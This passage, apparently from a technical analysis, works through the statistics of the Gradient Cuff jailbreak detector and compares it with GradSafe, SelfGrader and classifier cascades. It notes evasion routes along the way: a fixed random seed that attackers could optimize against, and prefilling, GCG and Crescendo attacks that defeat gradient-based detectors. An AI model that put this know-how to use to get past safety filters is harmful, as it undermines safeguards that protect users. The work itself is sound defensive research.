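where the second sum runs over all pairs of different directions. The Gaussian vectors are about 64 units long and nearly perpendicular, so every ‖uᵢ‖² is close to 4,096 and the second sum adds very little. This leaves

‖g(x)‖ ≈ (√(d/P)/μ) × D, where D = √(Σ Δᵢ²/P).

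D is the root-mean-square change in the refusal rate. At the standard settings, the multiplier is √409.6/0.02, or 1,012, and the approximation is within about 2% in 95% of draws. The random directions determine which inputs the detector tests, but once it has counted the refusals, the directions' 40,960 entries hardly affect the score.

We can also work out how much the gradient contributes. *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* gives the variance of the averaged estimator. Adding up the variances of all the entries and the squared length of the mean shows that the average squared score is about

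1,024,000 × (average squared change) + 0.9 × ‖∇φ_μ(x)‖².

Since the smoothed gradient can't be longer than 19.9, the second term is at most about 360. The squared score must reach about 17,200 to meet Vicuna's threshold of 131.19, and the second term can supply only about 2% of that. For LLaMA-2's threshold of 429.33, it can supply about 0.2%. A steep slope can raise the score only by changing the refusal rate at the copies, and anything else that changes that rate by the same amount raises the score equally.

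### The highest published scores

Hu and colleagues report quartiles of the score for GCG prompts and for prompts from the adapted GCG attack. Dividing them by 1,012 gives the root-mean-square changes in brackets:

| Model and attack | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, GCG | 862.47 (0.85) | 1,013.24 (1.00) | 1,013.24 (1.00) |
| LLaMA-2, adapted GCG | 693.07 (0.68) | 929.72 (0.92) | 1,013.24 (1.00) |
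| Vicuna, GCG | 557.88 (0.55) | 875.83 (0.87) | 1,003.08 (0.99) |
| Vicuna, adapted GCG | 375.41 (0.37) | 636.38 (0.63) | 867.15 (0.86) |

The maximum change is 1.00. For a prompt that passed the vote, this means the model answered the original all ten times and refused the copies all 100 times. On LLaMA-2, at least half of the GCG prompts in the table reached this maximum. Vicuna's upper quartile of 1,003.08 is also close to the score we would expect if the model had answered the original all ten times and refused the copies 99 times out of 100.

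The value 1,013.24 appears three times. If the program had drawn new directions for each prompt, scores at the ceiling would have varied with a standard deviation of about 11, so it seems to have reused the same ten directions for every prompt. This fits Hu and colleagues' published code, which fixes the random seed at 13 by default to make results reproducible. In deployment, a known seed would be a weakness, because an attacker with the model's weights could look for a prompt that keeps working when perturbed in just those ten directions.

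### An isolated point instead of a slope

At the ceiling, g(x) is −50 times the average of ten random vectors, so its direction depends only on the random seed, not on the prompt.

Both gradients that the score might represent are close to zero there. As shown earlier, a smooth φ has a gradient of zero at a prompt that the model always answers. φ_μ is close to its minimum of 0, because the model refuses at the perturbed points. To see that φ_μ must also be flat, let v be the unit vector along ∇φ_μ(x). Then μ‖∇φ_μ(x)‖ equals the covariance between φ(x + μu) and v·u. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and v·u has a standard deviation of 1, so

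‖∇φ_μ(x)‖ ≤ (standard deviation of φ over the perturbed points)/μ.

If the model refuses at every perturbed point, that standard deviation is zero, and so is the smoothed gradient.

The highest score therefore marks an isolated point, a prompt that works while every tested copy around it fails. We can compare this case with the flat boundary described earlier:

| Position of the prompt | Copies refused, on average | Length of ∇φ_μ | Root-mean-square score |
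|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 from a flat boundary | 2% | 2.7 | 153 |
| 0.02 from a flat boundary | 16% | 12.1 | 403 |
| Just inside a flat boundary | 50% | 19.9 | 716 |
| Isolated, with refusals all around | 100% | 0 | 1,012 |

In the first three rows, the score rises with the smoothed gradient, but not in proportion to it. In the last row, the gradient disappears and the score reaches its maximum. Individual scores in the first row also vary widely. About 79% of the time, all ten random directions miss the boundary and the score is zero, while a single refused copy gives a score of about 320.

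The same counts can help distinguish a slope from an isolated point. The mean squared change is the square of the average change plus the variance of the changes across the copies. On a straight slope, increases and decreases cancel on average, so almost all of the mean squared change comes from the variance. For an isolated point, all of it comes from the average change, which estimates φ_μ(x) − φ(x). In the prompt worked through earlier, the refusal rate rose by 0.23 on average, so the squared average contributes 0.053 of the 0.131 total and the variance contributes 0.078. A detector could record both parts without any extra model calls.

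The ceiling scores are also evidence against the worry that the perturbation might simply turn the model's output into nonsense. The keyword rule would count nonsense as a non-refusal, but the model refused these copies every time. However, Hu and colleagues don't state whether they excluded prompts that failed the vote from the quartiles. A prompt that the model always refused, with copies it never refused, would get the same maximum score because the score doesn't depend on the sign of the change. φ_μ would still be flat in that case, but near 1 instead of near 0.

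The published plots of the refusal loss can't show how wide the isolated regions are, because each plot averages over many prompts. Their steps of 0.001 are fine enough to show where refusals return, but only plots of single prompts would show whether φ falls gradually or all at once.

The adapted GCG attack reduces D directly, because its suffix has to work on noisy copies too. On Vicuna it lowered the median D from 0.87 to 0.63, but even the lower quartile, 0.37, was far above the threshold. The test may understate what such an attack can do, because the printed algorithm adds Gaussian vectors to the embeddings without multiplying them by μ. If the code did the same, the attack was optimized against noise 50 times as strong as the detector's.

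### What the thresholds mean

Dividing the two thresholds by 1,012 gives 0.13 for Vicuna and 0.42 for LLaMA-2. The detector therefore rejects a prompt when the prompt's refusal rate typically changes by more than 13 percentage points on Vicuna or 42 points on LLaMA-2.

Because D squares the changes before averaging them, a few large changes count for more than many small ones:

| What happens at the ten copies | D | Score | Above Vicuna's threshold? | Above LLaMA-2's? |
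|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten change by 0.1 | 0.10 | 101 | No | No |
| One changes by 0.5, nine don't change | 0.16 | 160 | Yes | No |
| One changes by 1, nine don't change | 0.32 | 320 | Yes | No |
| Two change by 1, eight don't change | 0.45 | 453 | Yes | Yes |

Both thresholds exceed the smoothed gradient's maximum length of 19.9, partly because using ten directions makes the estimated gradient about 20 times too long. If we divide the thresholds by 20.2 to correct for this, Vicuna's corresponds to a gradient of length 6.5, which is possible, but LLaMA-2's corresponds to 21.2, which is still above the maximum. A straight slope that produced a typical change of 0.42 at this radius would take φ outside the range from 0 to 1. So when a LLaMA-2 prompt reaches the threshold, part of its score must come from curvature, an abrupt boundary or sampling noise.

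The default threshold of 100 in the published code corresponds to a change of only 0.10. Hu and colleagues' example command runs LLaMA-2 with this default, so someone who copies it would use less than a quarter of the paper's threshold and should expect many more false alarms.

### The noise floor

If the perturbation has no effect, so that the model refuses the original and every copy with the same probability p, each Δᵢ still has a variance of 2p(1 − p)/N. The root-mean-square score from sampling noise alone, the noise floor, is therefore

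1,012 × √(2p(1 − p)/N).

| Refusal probability p | Typical change due to noise | Noise floor at N = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 45 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 136 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 226 |

Vicuna's threshold of 131 falls within this range. A prompt that Vicuna refuses one time in ten will almost always pass the vote, and it then scores around the threshold even if the perturbation has no effect. The code's default threshold of 100 is at the floor for a prompt refused one time in twenty.

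Individual scores can be far from the floor because all ten changes share the same baseline, f(x). For the prompt with p = 0.1, the baseline is correct if exactly one of the first ten responses is a refusal, and the score is then typically about 96. It is about 139 with zero or two refusals, and about 224 with three. The same prompt can therefore fall on either side of Vicuna's threshold, depending on the first ten responses. Testing more directions doesn't reduce this part of the noise, because every new copy is compared with the same baseline.

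LLaMA-2's threshold of 429 is nearly twice the highest floor. It was chosen to target a 5% false positive rate on the validation prompts. If the vote rejected about 1% of them, as it did on the test prompts, about 4% must have scored at least 429. Sampling noise could rarely produce a score that high, so the perturbation must have changed how LLaMA-2 responded to some harmless requests. In this respect LLaMA-2 seems to differ from the model that Lin and colleagues tested, which didn't refuse benign prompts after they added noise.

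### A quantity that few directions can measure

g(x) fails as an estimate of the gradient vector because ten directions miss almost all of the space. The mean squared change avoids this problem because the bound on its standard deviation doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. With exact refusal rates, each squared change lies between 0 and 1, so the average over P random directions has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√P). For ten directions, this limit is 0.16 whether the embeddings have 40 dimensions or 4,096.

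If φ is nearly linear around the prompt, the change along u is μ times u·∇φ(x), and u·∇φ(x) is Gaussian with variance ‖∇φ(x)‖². Dividing the mean squared change by μ² therefore also gives an unbiased estimate of the squared gradient length, with a relative error of √(2/P).

Research on estimating the trace of a matrix A, the sum of its diagonal entries, gives the same error. The standard method averages uᵀAu over random vectors u. According to *Hutch++* (2020), the variance with ℓ Gaussian vectors is 2/ℓ times the sum of the squared entries of A. If A = ∇φ(x)∇φ(x)ᵀ, then uᵀAu is the squared slope along u, the trace is ‖∇φ(x)‖², and the sum of the squared entries is ‖∇φ(x)‖⁴. With ℓ = P, the relative error is √(2/P).

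| Directions P | Relative error of the squared length | Approximate relative error of the length |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 22% |
| 50 | 20% | 10% |
| 100 | 14% | 7% |

*Randomized matrix computations* (2024) recommends random signs or points on a sphere over Gaussian vectors because they give trace estimates with lower variance. The choice hardly matters here, since in 4,096 dimensions a sphere would reduce the variance by less than 0.1%, and random signs would help noticeably only if a few entries dominated the gradient. The paper also notes that trace estimates are more accurate when many dimensions of the matrix contribute. A matrix built from a single gradient has only one such dimension, which makes it the hardest case. Even then, the error doesn't grow with d.

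Numerical analysts have used this idea for decades to measure how sensitive a calculation is to its inputs. *Sensitivity analysis of epidemic forecasting and spreading on networks* (2025) applies a method that Kenney and Laub published in 1994 to forecasts of outbreak size. The forecast is the solution of an equation that is hard to differentiate, so the program changes the input distribution slightly along r random directions and solves the equation again each time. It makes the directions perpendicular to one another and one unit long, then estimates the gradient's length as

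(ω_r/ω_m) × √(ν₁² + … + ν_r²),

where νᵢ is the slope along direction i, m is the number of dimensions, and ω_m is the average absolute size of one component of a random unit vector in m dimensions. The factor ω_r/ω_m makes up for the part of the gradient that the r directions miss.

For ten directions in 4,096 dimensions, this factor is about 20.7. Gradient Cuff's Gaussian vectors are already about 64 units long, so applying the method to its counts requires dividing each slope by 64 before using the formula. The result is approximately D/μ, or one-twentieth of the published score. *Sensitivity analysis of epidemic forecasting and spreading on networks* reports that a fairly small r gives good estimates in practice, but its function values are numerical solutions of an equation and contain no sampling noise.

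Measured refusal rates are very noisy, and the noise doesn't average out because the changes are squared. Suppose φ is linear with a gradient of length 5, and the model refuses about half the time. The true mean squared change is 0.1², or 0.01, but with ten sampled responses per point, the measured value averages about 0.06. Dividing by μ² and taking the square root would then give a length of about 12 instead of 5, however many directions we averaged over.

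### Subtracting the noise

The refusal counts themselves provide an estimate of the noise. For N independent responses, f(1 − f)/(N − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the variance of f. Subtracting it at both points gives a corrected mean squared change:

M = (1/P) Σ [ (fᵢ − f₀)² − fᵢ(1 − fᵢ)/(N − 1) − f₀(1 − f₀)/(N − 1) ],

where f₀ is the share of non-refusals at the original prompt and fᵢ is the share at copy i. If the responses are independent, M averages to the true mean squared change at any N of at least 2. For a nearly linear φ, M/μ² is then an unbiased estimate of the squared gradient length.

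The correction fully solves one of the detector's problems, which is that a single refusal can raise a harmless prompt's score. As shown earlier, a harmless prompt with one refusal among its 110 responses scores 32 if the refusal is in a copy and 101 if it is in the baseline. M is exactly zero in both cases, because one refusal in ten responses gives a squared change of 0.01 and an estimated noise variance of 0.09/9 = 0.01.

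For the prompt worked through by hand, the average squared change is 0.131. Subtracting the estimated noise, 0.019 at the copies and 0.018 at the baseline, leaves M = 0.095. This lowers the root-mean-square change from 0.36 to 0.31 and the equivalent score from 366 to 311. At the ceiling, every fᵢ is 0 and f₀ is 1, so the correction is zero.

M can be negative, and often is when the perturbation has no effect. An operator who averages M over many prompts should keep the negative values, because replacing them with zero would bring the bias back.

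The correction also does not remove the scatter in M. For a prompt refused half the time and unaffected by the perturbation, M averages zero but has a standard deviation of about 0.04 at the standard settings. Most of this scatter comes from the shared baseline. A true root-mean-square change of 0.2 would raise M's average by only about 0.04.

### An interval that includes the baseline

An operator can estimate the uncertainty of M by resampling the data, a method known as the bootstrap:

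1. Draw ten of the ten perturbed copies at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Keep each copy's refusal count.
2. Draw ten of the ten original responses in the same way, and compute a new f₀ to use with all the selected copies.
3. Compute M from these counts, then subtract f₀(1 − f₀)/(N − 1) once more, using the f₀ from the actual data.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

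Resampling the copies accounts for both the choice of directions and the noise in each copy's count. It does not account for error in the baseline, so the second step is needed. The extra subtraction is needed because redrawing the baseline adds its sampling noise a second time.

*Randomized matrix computations* uses the sample variance of a trace estimate to decide when to stop drawing random vectors. The same approach would give too much confidence here if it used only the variation among copies. For the prompt worked through by hand, that variation gives M a standard error of about 0.07. The baseline contributes a similar amount, and the combined standard error is about 0.10, which is larger than M.

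After setting negative values of M to zero, the resulting 95% interval for the root-mean-square change runs from zero to about 0.55, or from zero to about 560 on the scale of the published scores. This range includes both thresholds. Intervals based on only ten directions tend to be too narrow, so the uncertainty is probably larger.

Resampling fails when all the copies give the same result. At the ceiling, every resample gives M = 1, so the interval has no width. But if 26% of all directions left the prompt working, ten random directions would still all produce refusals about 5% of the time. A prompt at the ceiling could therefore have a true root-mean-square change as low as 0.86, the square root of 0.74.

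The same calculation is more troubling for a prompt with no refusals in any of its 110 responses. Its score is zero, and resampling again gives a zero-width interval. But if 26% of directions changed the model from always answering to always refusing, a sample of ten random directions would include none of them about 5% of the time. The true root-mean-square change would then be 0.51, equivalent to a score of about 516, which is above both thresholds.

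## What a fixed number of model calls buys

Gradient Cuff's score takes N(P + 1) responses, which is 110 when N = P = 10. An operator could use the same 110 responses to test more directions, sample more responses to each copy, or estimate the baseline more precisely. The best choice depends on where the score's variance comes from.

### Three sources of variance

The corrected mean squared change M is easier to analyse than the published score because its average doesn't depend on N or P. Let N₀ be the number of responses to the original prompt, which Gradient Cuff sets equal to N. Let δ be the true change in φ along a random direction and m its average over all directions. Let s² be the variance of a single response, and assume that it is the same at every point. The main terms in the variance of M are then

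V/P + 4s²E[δ²]/(NP) + 4s²m²/N₀,

where V is the variance of δ² between directions.

The first term comes from variation between directions, since some bring the refusal back and others don't. The second comes from response noise at the copies. The third comes from error in the shared baseline f(x), which using more directions doesn't reduce.

Suppose the model refuses a jailbreak 20% of the time. Half of all directions leave that rate unchanged, and the other half raise it to 80%. The true M is 0.18, which corresponds to a published score of about 429, right at LLaMA-2's threshold. With Gradient Cuff's settings, the variance divides as follows, with the smaller terms included:

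| Source | Share of the variance | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between directions | 28% | Larger P |
| Response noise at the copies | 11% | Larger P or N |
| Error in the baseline | 61% | Larger N₀ |

The baseline causes most of the variance although it receives only 10 of the 110 responses. M has a standard deviation of 0.107, so scores between about 270 and 540 would be common for this one prompt.

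### Dividing the budget

For a given N, write the variance as A/P + C/N₀, where A = V + 4s²E[δ²]/N and C = 4s²m². With NP + N₀ held fixed, the variance is smallest when

N₀ = P√(NC/A).

In the example with N = 5, this gives about 15 directions and 34 baseline responses. The table compares several ways of dividing the calls. The last column is for a prompt that the model refuses 20% of the time, with or without perturbation.

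| N₀ | P | N | Total responses | Standard deviation of M, jailbreak | Standard deviation of M, unaffected prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 110 | 0.107 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 20 | 5 | 110 | 0.098 | 0.028 |
| 30 | 8 | 10 | 110 | 0.088 | 0.013 |
| 30 | 16 | 5 | 110 | 0.076 | 0.016 |
| 30 | 40 | 2 | 110 | 0.070 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 210 | 0.094 | 0.025 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 220 | 0.085 | 0.013 |

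Using 30 baseline responses and 16 directions with five responses each makes M more precise for the jailbreak than doubling either N or P in the original design would. The extra baseline responses would also improve the first step, because a prompt that the model refuses 70% of the time would pass the vote less than 2% of the time instead of about 15%.

If the operator cared only about the jailbreak, the smallest possible N would be best, because a response along a new direction gives information about both the direction and the refusal rate. But a larger N reduces the noise for unaffected prompts. Their directions don't differ, so only response noise is left, and it is large at N = 2, as the last column shows. A larger N also takes slightly less computation for the same number of calls, because the N responses to one copy can share the work of reading the prompt.

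The best division varies between prompts. Where the refusal rate changes linearly around a prompt, m is close to zero and the baseline needs few extra responses. The baseline needs more when perturbation mostly pushes the refusal rate in one direction, as it does around an isolated jailbreak. An operator could estimate V, m and s² from a sample of prompts and choose a compromise division to use for all prompts.

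### Gradient Cuff's own ablation

Hu and colleagues tested the two simplest ways of using more calls. Starting from N = 5 and P = 1, which takes 10 responses, they either raised P to 3, 5 and 7 or raised N to 10, 15 and 20, reaching 40 responses in each case. With a target false positive rate of 10%, raising P added 0.137 to the average true positive rate, while raising N added 0.026.

The variance formula predicts this order. Raising P from 1 to 7 lowers the standard deviation of M from 0.30 to 0.16, while raising N from 5 to 20 lowers it to 0.21. With P = 1, the detector tries a single direction, and if the jailbreak still works in that direction, sampling more responses won't reveal directions that would break it. In the example above, one direction misses half the time, while seven all miss less than 1% of the time.

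The gain of 0.026 may not even be real. Hu and colleagues' standard errors for similar averages are between 0.013 and 0.020.

The ablation's conclusion that adding directions is more efficient than adding responses rests on tests of designs with very few directions. In the example, at N = P = 10, adding responses helps more. Doubling the number of directions, P, lowers the standard deviation from 0.107 to 0.094, while doubling the number of responses, N, lowers it to 0.085 because N also sets the size of the baseline. The ablation never varied the baseline separately, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit of a larger N would come from enlarging the baseline alone.

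### Running time

A graphics processor can generate many responses at once, so 110 responses take much less than 110 times as long as one. Hu and colleagues found that LLaMA-2 took 0.42 seconds to respond to a prompt without a defence. With batching, the full detector took 11.2 times as long, or about 4.7 seconds. When the first step rejected the prompt, the detector needed only ten responses and took 0.97 seconds, 2.3 times the undefended time.

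On Vicuna they also recorded memory:

| Defence | Time per prompt | Largest memory use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 s | 26.1 GB |
| Perplexity filter | 0.44 s | 26.1 GB |
| SmoothLLM | 4.24 s | 42.8 GB |
| Gradient Cuff | 4.59 s | 42.4 GB |

These times come from one 80 GB graphics card processing a single prompt. The undefended model took 0.41 seconds, so its responses were probably very short. *SelfGrader* later measured nearly 40 seconds for Gradient Cuff on another model and card. Batching also saves less on a busy server, which already fills its batches with other users' requests, so 110 extra responses take up capacity that could have served those users.

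The early exit mostly speeds up the rejection of attacks. The vote rejected only about 1% of Hu and colleagues' benign test prompts, so nearly every ordinary user would wait for the full 110 responses.

### Stopping when the evidence is clear

Gradient Cuff could flag some prompts sooner with almost no effect on its verdicts. The score depends on the sum of the squared changes, which can only grow as the detector tests more copies. Vicuna's threshold corresponds to a sum of about 0.17 over ten copies. If the model answers the original every time and refuses the first copy every time, the sum is already 1, and the detector could stop after 20 responses. On LLaMA-2, where the sum must exceed about 1.8, it could stop after two such copies, or 30 responses. Stopping early doesn't help with benign prompts, because the last copy could still push the sum over the threshold.

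Sequential testing can end a test early with either result. In the standard method, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the tester states two hypotheses and, after each observation, updates the ratio of the data's probabilities under them. The test stops as soon as the ratio is high enough to accept one hypothesis or low enough to accept the other.

Suppose the model refuses perturbed copies 5% of the time for a typical benign prompt and 50% of the time for a typical jailbreak. The detector draws a new direction for every response, so the observations are independent. It keeps a running total:

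- A refusal adds ln(0.50/0.05), or 2.30.
- A non-refusal adds ln(0.50/0.95), or −0.64.

For target error rates of 1% false alarms and 5% missed jailbreaks, Wald's rule flags the prompt when the total reaches ln(0.95/0.01) = 4.55 and clears it when the total falls to ln(0.05/0.99) = −2.99. The rule therefore flags a prompt if the first two responses are refusals and clears it if none of the first five are.

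The test needs about 6.5 responses on average for the benign prompt and 6.1 for the jailbreak. A fixed-size test would need 13 to meet the same error targets, so stopping early saves about half. The saving is far larger compared with the 100 responses in Gradient Cuff's second step, but much of it comes from the sequential test having an easier task, since it only has to separate two refusal rates that are far apart.

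The test would also give wrong results when neither hypothesis is true. If the model refused a harmless but sensitive prompt 30% of the time with or without perturbation, the total would tend to rise and the test would usually flag the prompt. To avoid this, the detector would have to replace the 5% with the prompt's own refusal rate, which again requires a good baseline.

A strictly sequential test can't use batching, because it needs each response to determine whether to request another. Small batches are a reasonable compromise. After ten copies, the test in the example would have reached a verdict on about 94% of the benign prompts and 88% of the jailbreaks. Judging by Hu and colleagues' times, ten baseline responses followed by ten copies would take about two seconds instead of nearly five.

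A related defence, RA-LLM, provides some evidence that early stopping works in practice. It deletes random parts of a prompt and counts how often the model refuses the result. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (Candogan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ran RA-LLM with up to 20 copies per prompt and let it stop once the verdict was settled. It used 10.25 calls on average on Llama 2 and 9.93 on Vicuna, about half the maximum.

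### Probabilities in place of counts

A detector can also reduce noise by reading the model's token probabilities instead of sampling every token. Suppose the response to a prompt has two equally likely openings, one followed by a refusal 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. The overall refusal probability is 0.5, so a single sampled response has variance 0.25. If the detector reads the probabilities of the openings and samples the same number of continuations from each, the variance per response falls to 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475, because only the uncertainty within each opening remains. Ten responses then give as precise an estimate as about 53 sampled the ordinary way.

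Several detectors use gradients or token scores instead of the refusal rate. The model computes these deterministically, apart from small rounding differences.

### Exact gradients in GradSafe

*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses backpropagation to compute exact gradients. The detector pairs the user's prompt with the response "Sure" and computes the loss, which is high when the model assigns that response a low probability. It then calculates how the loss would change with each of the model's weights.

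To find the useful weights, Xie and colleagues compared gradients for two unsafe and two safe prompts. They divided Llama-2's weight matrices into about 2.5 million rows and columns and kept those whose gradients pointed in similar directions for the unsafe prompts but not for the safe ones. GradSafe scores a new prompt by the average cosine similarity between its gradients and those stored from the unsafe prompts. This compares the gradients' directions, which Gradient Cuff discards, and ignores their lengths. GradSafe differentiates with respect to the weights, not the prompt's embeddings, so it doesn't measure whether a small change to the prompt would restore the refusal.

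On XSTest, which contains 250 safe prompts that can look dangerous and 200 unsafe ones, GradSafe had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.936 (1 is a perfect ranking), and Llama Guard had 0.889. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, GradSafe had 0.755 and Llama Guard had 0.635. GradSafe seems to need a safety-trained model, because its XSTest result fell to 0.574 on a version of Llama-2 without safety training.

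GradSafe needs one forward and one backward pass and no sampled responses, but backpropagation requires a lot of memory. *SelfGrader* measured 3.23 seconds per prompt and about 50 GB of additional memory for GradSafe on Llama-3-8B.

GradSafe's main weakness is detecting disguised requests. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured its detection rates on three newer models, with the threshold set so that it flagged 10% of XSTest's safe prompts. The tests included prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer.

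| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain harmful request) | 99.4% | 88.1% | 100.0% |
| Prefilling | 0% | 1.7% | 12.0% |
| GCG | 17.7% | 36.7% | 76.4% |
| AutoDAN | 10.0% | 2.0% | 76.0% |

Hu, Wang and colleagues argue that these attacks make "Sure" a natural continuation, so the gradient no longer shows any resistance to it. GradSafe therefore works best on plain requests, most of which these models would have refused anyway.

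### Exact gradients over several turns

Attackers can also spread a harmful request over a conversation. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) extended GradSafe to this case by scoring each user turn, alone or together with the turns before it, and using the highest turn score as the conversation's score. This takes one backward pass per turn. They tested it on 537 jailbreak conversations written by people.

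The reported area under the ROC curve is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random benign conversation. With windows of three turns, it was 0.98 for synthetic benign conversations and 0.76 for real ones from the WildChat collection. A threshold that flagged 8.7% of the synthetic conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones. Scoring each turn separately worked best on the real conversations, with an area of 0.81. Even then, the detector caught only 51% of attacks at a false positive rate of 10%.

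The results were worse for Crescendo, an automated attack that starts with innocent questions and escalates gradually. For its successful conversations, the area was 0.50 (chance level) with single turns and 0.31 with windows of three turns. On Qwen2.5-7B, even the attacks written by people were hard to separate from real chats, with areas between 0.55 and 0.59.

Sampling noise did not cause these failures. Even an exact score can rank benign conversations above attacks, so more model calls would help a finite-difference detector only where the underlying refusal rates differ.

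### Token scores in a single pass

Candogan and colleagues noticed that a benign prompt usually leaves the model with one or two likely opening tokens, while a jailbreak spreads the probability over more of them. Their detector records the log probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each of the first five output positions, then passes these 250 numbers to a support vector machine classifier that they trained on attacks and benign prompts.

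They count this as one pass, although a model normally needs another short step for each token it generates after the first. The detector took 0.23 seconds per prompt on Llama 2 and 0.36 on a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, while SmoothLLM with ten copies took about 20 and 24 seconds.

On Llama 2, the method caught 99.8% of attacks and flagged at most 0.25% of benign prompts. On Vicuna, it caught 93.7% of attacks but flagged about 12% of benign prompts. On GPT-4, it caught 85% of attacks and flagged 9.5% of benign prompts using only the five most likely tokens at each of 25 positions, which was all the provider revealed.

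Unlike Gradient Cuff, the classifier needs successful attacks to learn from. For Vicuna, the training set contained 590, and the main test used the same four kinds of attack. One result suggests that the classifier doesn't need many examples of each kind. After training on only five PAP attacks, which rely on persuasion, it caught 84% of the PAP attacks in the test set, although there were only 25.

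### A grade from the model itself

*SelfGrader* has the model grade the prompt from 0 to 100 under two instructions, one for how malicious the prompt is and one for how benign. The detector computes each grade from the scores the model assigns to the 101 number tokens as its first output token, rather than sampling a grade. It converts the 20 highest scores to probabilities and averages the grades, weighted by those probabilities. It then subtracts the benign grade from 100 and averages the result with the malicious grade. A prompt with a malicious grade of 70 and a benign grade of 20 would get (70 + 80)/2, or 75, and the detector would block it because the default threshold is 50.

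Reading these grades took 0.77 seconds on Llama-3-8B, slightly less than the 0.86 seconds the model took to respond without a defence. On average across six kinds of attack, 2.5% of the jailbreak prompts got past the detector and 0.11% produced harmful output. The false positive rate was 1.9%.

These results depend heavily on the wording of the instructions. Both sets of instructions include graded example prompts. Removing the examples let 70% of jailbreak prompts past the detector, and removing the question about how benign the prompt is raised the false positive rate to 29%. The method also assumes that the model can recognize harm when asked directly. On MultiJail, a collection of harmful requests in many languages, 11.8% of the prompts got through.

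### The cost of a deployed classifier

Developers of large commercial systems have much smaller computing budgets for safeguards. Anthropic guards its Claude models with classifiers, and the first generation increased computation by about 23%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) concludes that this extra computation and a 0.38% refusal rate on production traffic limited how widely Anthropic could use them.

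Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the overhead of the successor to the company's constitutional classifiers at about 1%, the latest overhead figure from a developer. In this system, a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. According to *Exstill* (2026), the 1% is an estimate based on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The system's refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic.

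*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this arrangement, called a cascade, to early work on object detection in images, where a first test that took little computation discarded most of the candidates. The drawback of a cascade is that the stronger classifier never examines an attack that the first test misses.

A newer Anthropic method asks Claude to assess each conversation right after it responds. The model has already processed the conversation, so the assessment needs only a short instruction and a few output tokens. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) doesn't give the overhead as a percentage. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, with a false positive rate of 1%. Because the assessment comes after the response, it can reveal misuse but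 can't stop that response.

An operator could use a finite-difference detector as the last and most compute-intensive stage of a cascade. If each of the 110 responses took as much compute as an ordinary answer, a 1% compute overhead would allow a full test of only about one prompt in 11,000. A sequential version that used 20 responses could test one in 2,000. Cutting off each response after its first few words would allow more tests, but the detector would miss refusals that come later.

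## Thresholds, false alarms and independent tests

After choosing how many responses to sample, an operator must set the score threshold for rejecting a prompt. Hu and colleagues set it using only benign prompts. Their procedure caps the false alarm rate on those prompts, but the rate on later prompts can be higher or lower.

### A false positive rate estimated from n prompts

Suppose an operator scores n benign prompts and uses the k-th largest score as the threshold. The n scores divide the number line into n + 1 gaps, k of which lie above the threshold. A new benign prompt from the same source is equally likely to score in any of the gaps. The false positive rate therefore averages k/(n + 1) over many repetitions of the whole calibration.

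An operator calibrates only once, though, and a few unusual prompts can push the threshold too high or too low. If no two scores are equal, the true false positive rate follows a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution, which has variance

k(n − k + 1) / ((n + 1)²(n + 2)).

For a target of 5%, this gives:

| Benign prompts n | k | Standard deviation of the true rate | Middle 90% of true rates |
|---|---|---|---|
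| 100 | 5 | 2.1 points | 2.0% to 8.9% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.7 points | 3.9% to 6.2% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.2 points | 4.6% to 5.4% |

With 100 prompts, an operator who aims for 5% could easily end up with 3% or 8%.

Gradient Cuff's rule sets the threshold one place further down the list of scores. With 100 prompts, a 5% target and no prompts rejected by the vote, the threshold is the sixth-largest score, so five prompts lie above it. On average, 5.9% of new prompts (6/101) would then exceed the threshold. With 1,000 prompts, the average is 5.1%.

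Tied scores can lower the false positive rate but not raise it, because the detector flags only scores strictly above the threshold. Every prompt that the model never refuses scores exactly zero, and other scores can coincide too because refusal counts are whole numbers. Ties may partly explain why the rates that Hu and colleagues measured, 2.2% and 3.4%, were below their 5% target. Chance could also explain it, because they had only 100 test prompts, and three false alarms in 100 prompts are compatible with any true rate from about 0.6% to 8.5%.

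The detector catches more attacks when the target false positive rate is higher. When Hu and colleagues raised the target to about 13% in a separate comparison on LLaMA-2, the true positive rate rose from 0.883 to 0.968 and the measured false positive rate from 0.022 to 0.070.

### When the calibration stops applying

The Beta distribution describes the random variation that comes from drawing n prompts from a fixed source and scoring them with a fixed detector. It doesn't account for later changes in the prompts, the model or the sampling settings.

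In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calibrated Gradient Cuff to a 5% false positive rate on Dolly, a set of everyday instructions written by people. The rate rose to 12% when they tested it on harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as a question about baking a bomb-shaped cake. They had excluded requests that the model itself refused, so the rate for all such requests would probably be higher.

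Adding some of these requests to the benign data lowered the rate from 12% to 8%, but it also lowered the detection rate for GCG prompts from 90% to 85%. Gradient Cuff has no trained parts, so the extra data presumably raised the threshold. A higher threshold makes the detector less sensitive to every kind of prompt.

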